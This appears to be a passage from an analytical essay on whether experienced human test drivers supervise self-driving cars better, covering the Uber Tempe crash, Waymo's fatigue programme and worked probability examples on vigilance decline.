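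Despite this, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

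The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. An ordinary driver could probably have responded in that time, but even a very skilled one could not have avoided her with one second left. Better driving skills would have made little difference unless they had also made the operator look up sooner.

According to the report, the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the automated system were not factors in the crash. This doesn't mean that the investigators tested whether a more experienced driver would have watched the road.

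The crash isn't a clear example of the vigilance decrement either. The operator's show had started before the trip did, so her attention was divided from the beginning, although the trip was also long enough for attention to fade. It had lasted about 39 minutes on public roads, and the car had been driving itself for about 19. The NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which fits the idea that a driver who has learned to trust a car can start a shift already complacent. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of her earlier videos, so it is unknown whether she watched more carefully on her first run than on her 73rd.

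Her uneventful runs were weak evidence that she was a good monitor, because a test driver's clean record in a reliable car mostly reflects the car's reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needed the driver to intervene once in every 1,000 runs. Someone who never looked at the road would have a 93 percent chance of completing 73 runs without trouble (0.999⁷³).

Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber checked too rarely for this count to show how common phone use was.

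Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash. One operator had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop, but a new tablet allowed one person to do both. The NTSB points out that the second operator could have noticed a hazard and had also served as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. The change also increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

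When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Before the crash, operators could drive up to four and a half hours before a mandatory break, although Uber recommended a 20-minute break every two and a half hours.

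### How Waymo tries to keep drivers alert

*The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a Waymo company post, describes a crash in Mountain View, California, in which the test driver saw a car abruptly move towards the test vehicle and took control. While the driver was operating it manually, the vehicle hit and injured a motorcyclist. This driver noticed the danger and acted, whereas the operator in Tempe noticed too late to act.

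*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) focuses on keeping drivers alert by combining ways to prevent fatigue, detect it, and reduce its effects during road tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes how this works in practice.

Waymo's drivers learn to avoid fatigue and recognise its signs, and they regularly fill in a short survey about how alert they feel. Waymo does not intend the survey to measure job performance, so a tired driver has less reason to lie. Supervisors may respond with a break or some physical activity, and can assign other work for the day to a driver who isn't fit to drive. An automated system also monitors the driver, and can sound a tone, vibrate the seat, flash a light, and send live video to a person elsewhere who judges whether the driver is fatigued.

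Waymo concluded from more than ten years of road operations that preventing and monitoring fatigue were not enough. It therefore gives drivers small mental tasks during monotonous stretches. Either the driver or a computer program can start these tasks. CleanTechnica understands that they include questions about the weather or the state of the road, which the driver answers with a button on the steering wheel.

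Adams's experiment with added decisions partly supports this, but extra work can also compete with monitoring, as it did in the complacency experiments. A question about the road is probably safer than an unrelated puzzle, because the driver has to look outside to answer it. CleanTechnica gives no figures for how much these tasks improve error detection.

The programme also deals mainly with fatigue, and a rested driver can still stop checking a car he trusts. The seat alarms and live video may help if he looks away from the road, but neither they nor his own reports are likely to reveal that his mind has wandered.

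### Why crash records can't settle the question

The Tempe operator knew the route well and didn't notice the pedestrian in time. This doesn't show that experience offers no protection, because we don't know how often other operators, experienced or new, noticed similar pedestrians in time. Uber's fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB says in one place that operators encountered jaywalkers "routinely" and in another that they did so "occasionally", but it gives no count, so we can't calculate the share of these encounters that operators handled safely.

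Even a long list of crashes would not show whether experienced drivers crash less often, unless it also recorded how many hours each group worked. Suppose a company records ten crashes, eight of them with experienced drivers supervising. If experienced drivers worked 90 percent of the hours, they crashed less than half as often per hour as new drivers, but if they worked half of the hours, they crashed four times as often.

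Hours of work are only a rough measure of exposure, because a test driver is needed only when the car makes an error. An employer may assign experienced drivers to the busiest streets or the newest software, where the car makes more errors. They could then crash more per hour than novices while catching a larger share of the errors. A fair comparison would be based on the share of the car's errors that each group missed.

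To find out whether experience slows the decline, researchers would also need to calculate the rate of these errors at each stage of a watch. Otherwise crashes could seem to cluster early, like the Canadian controllers' errors, only because fewer watches last into a second hour. Robotaxis with a human safety monitor could provide this evidence, but counts of crashes or interventions would not be enough. The records would have to link each error, including those the monitor missed, to the monitor's experience and time on watch.

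The errors that drivers miss are the hardest to find. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends documenting every unplanned intervention, which captures the errors that drivers caught, but a missed error that does no harm may not appear in these reports. To find it, engineers would have to search the car's recordings for moments when the car should have acted differently, then check whether the driver reacted.

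### Noticing an error and handling it

The consortium divides the test driver's job into anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle when one occurs. A simple calculation shows why it matters which of these improves with experience. The chance that a driver deals successfully with an error is

P(success) = P(notices the error) × P(handles it, once noticed)

In this invented example, novices and experts both notice 95 percent of errors at the start of a watch and 70 percent at the end. Novices successfully handle 80 percent of the errors they notice, and experts handle 95 percent.

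| | Notices | Handles, once noticed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, start of watch | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Novice, end of watch | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Expert, start of watch | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expert, end of watch | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Expert, end of watch, if experience halves the fall in noticing | 0.825 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

An employer choosing between an expert and a novice for the same shift should choose the expert, who does better at every point in the watch. But once the expert notices fewer than 80 percent of errors, as he does by the end of the watch, he does worse than a novice who has just started. More driving skill can't make up for this, because even someone who handled every noticed error perfectly would succeed only 70 percent of the time at the end.

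If experience halved the decline in noticing, an expert would still succeed 78 percent of the time at the end of the watch, slightly more often than a novice at the start. The case for letting veterans work longer watches depends on experience slowing the decline in this way, but there is a case for hiring them even if it doesn't.

The expert's success rate falls by 24 percentage points and the novice's by 20, although their rates of noticing problems fall by the same amount. Lapses of attention also reduce the better performer's performance more.

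Experienced drivers probably also recognise some hazards sooner, which these figures leave out. If this let the expert notice an extra 3 percent of errors throughout the watch, he would succeed 93 percent of the time at the start and 69 percent at the end, which is still below the fresh novice. Noticing earlier would also give him more time to act, but the calculation already gives him a high chance of handling what he notices.

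Shorter watches could help more than experience does. If another driver took over while the novice was still noticing 85 percent of errors, the novice's success rate would never fall below 68 percent, slightly higher than the expert's rate at the end of the full watch.

A second person in the car could also help. If two novices each notice 70 percent of errors late in a watch, and their lapses are independent, at least one of them notices 91 percent. If the one who notices can warn the driver without losing any time, the pair succeeds 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the expert alone. The real benefit would be smaller, because a spoken warning takes time and the novices' lapses would probably overlap. Both sit through the same dull road, and each may rely on the other. The benefit would also depend on giving the second person time to watch the road instead of a laptop.

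### What an employer should test

An employer who hires for experience mostly gets better handling and earlier recognition of hazards. Training can provide some of the same improvement in handling, since new drivers responded faster to takeover requests after a short course. In the example, raising the novice's handling from 80 to 90 percent would raise his success at the end of the watch from 56 to 63 percent, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the expert.

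The employer should also directly test whether a candidate can keep noticing errors. Candidates could supervise a simulated automated car for the length of a real watch, without knowing when it will err and without an alarm when it does. The test should record whether they noticed each error, how long they took, and what they did next. It should also count needless takeovers, because a candidate who takes over constantly can catch every error without being able to tell good driving from bad.

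If the errors come every minute, the test is no longer dull, and candidates will expect far more errors than they will meet on the road. But if errors are rare, each candidate must be tested for a long time to learn anything about them. Suppose a two-hour test has 12 errors, six in each hour, and a candidate notices 80 percent throughout. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 23 percentage points between the two hours, nearly as large as the decline in the example. Reducing this to 10 points would take 64 errors, or more than five such tests.

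Most employers would find it impractical to measure precisely how fast each candidate's detection rate falls during a watch. They may not need to, because public safety depends on how many errors a driver catches late in a watch, not on how many he caught earlier. A driver whose detection rate falls from 85 to 80 percent is safer at the end than one whose rate falls from 98 to 70 percent. Eye tracking could add information about every minute of the test, although a candidate can look at the road without taking it in.

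In the airport study of long sessions, hit rates varied far more between screeners than with workload or time into the session, so such a test may find real differences between drivers too. If test drivers differ as much as the screeners did, choosing them by how well they watch could help more than choosing them by how long they have driven. But baggage screening is a different task, and a company would have to check that its test predicts performance on the road.

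Past monitoring work is also worth asking about, especially if it involved active searching, as the specialist camera operators' work did. A former lifeguard or screener with an ordinary driving record might be a better test driver than a trucker who has driven a million kilometres. Nobody has compared them in a car, so this is a reason to let both take the test rather than to prefer the lifeguard or screener.

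Even a good hiring test only shows how well candidates can monitor when they know the employer is watching and a job depends on the result. It doesn't show how well they will monitor after 73 uneventful trips. The operator in Tempe might have passed such a test easily, and her employer could have learned more by watching a few of the recordings it already had.

For that reason, employers should keep measuring drivers' vigilance after hiring them. Airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, but a car company can't safely plant errors in traffic, and the consortium says that nobody should stage faults on public roads. A company could instead check whether drivers notice harmless events. Uber's operators already had to record unusual events, and a company could compare a driver's reports with the car's recordings to see what he had missed. If he reported events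 with a button on the steering wheel, he wouldn't have to look down at a tablet. The events would have to be rare and varied enough that reporting them didn't become routine. Even then, noticing an ambulance may not predict noticing that the car has failed to brake.

### The best case for experienced drivers

Experience can help a driver supervise a test vehicle even if it doesn't protect him from the vigilance decrement. An experienced driver is likely to see trouble developing sooner and to respond better when he has to act. He may also intervene more readily, as the expert air traffic controllers and Dutch driving assessors did, which is useful when a needless takeover does little harm. Even if he is as tired and bored as a beginner by the second hour, he will still catch some errors early enough to deal with them well.

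The argument for hiring experienced drivers is strongest when the car still drives poorly. According to Gardner Web's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*, SAE International distinguishes between the skills needed in early prototypes, which require frequent intervention, and those needed in more advanced vehicles. California similarly requires manufacturers to match a driver's training to the driver's experience with the system and to the system's maturity.

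With the same invented figures, the benefit of hiring experts could depend greatly on the stage of testing. Suppose an early prototype makes 1,000 errors over a test programme, often enough that all drivers stay alert and notice 95 percent of them. Novices would fail to deal with 240 errors and experts with about 98, so hiring experts would prevent about 142 failures. Now suppose a much better version makes only ten errors over the same distance, and drivers notice just 70 percent because they have so little to do. Novices would fail to deal with 4.4 errors and experts with 3.4, a difference of only one. If the company could keep novices noticing 95 percent of errors, through shorter watches or better supervision, they would fail to deal with 2.4, fewer than experts who notice 70 percent.
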